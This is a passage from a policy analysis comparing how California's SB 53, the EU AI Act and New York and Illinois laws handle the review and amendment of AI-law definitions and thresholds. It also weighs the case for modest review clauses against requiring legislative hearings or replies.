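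If the Commission concludes that the act should change, it can draft the amendment itself, which largely removes the need to find a sponsor. California's Department of Technology needs a legislator to take an interest. But Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, and members of Parliament have seldom mentioned evaluations of other EU laws in their questions. The Commission also helps to enforce the act, so it may be slow to report that its own work is failing.

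For numerical thresholds, the EU has something close to the power that California's legislators removed. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can change that number without a new law, and the change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months (they can extend the period by another three). Base closures also took effect by default, but either EU body can block a change alone, so legislators keep more control than members of Congress had over the list of closures.

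### The case for modest clauses

California's legislators had some good reasons to keep the decision for themselves. The definitions determine which companies must obey SB 53, and voters can hold legislators responsible for that choice. The Attorney General enforces the act in court, so if the same office could rewrite the definitions, it could expand its own power to sue or quietly exempt a company it did not want to confront.

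Another advantage is that the laws have no expiry date, so their opponents would have to win a vote to repeal them and could not just block a renewal. The existing duties will remain in force even if legislators ignore every report.

Narrow questions can also produce better reports. With three definitions to review and five things to consider, the Department of Technology has less room for the general advice that filled its first inventory of automated systems. New York's broader clause lets the office raise unforeseen problems, but if the office has little to say, it could fill the report with a summary of the year's AI news.

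With a stronger clause, SB 53 might also have lost the support it needed after the veto of SB 1047. Legislators made so many concessions at once that the outcome does not show whether giving up the Attorney General's power was necessary.

These arguments justify leaving out a default rule and an expiry date, but they don't explain why California and Illinois named no committee to receive the reports, or why none of the three states required a hearing or a written reply. These requirements would take some of a committee's time, especially in years when the agency recommends no change, but legislators would still make every decision and the law would stay in force. Under SB 53, the department could recommend an urgent change to the definition of a frontier model, and the Legislature would have no duty to discuss it.
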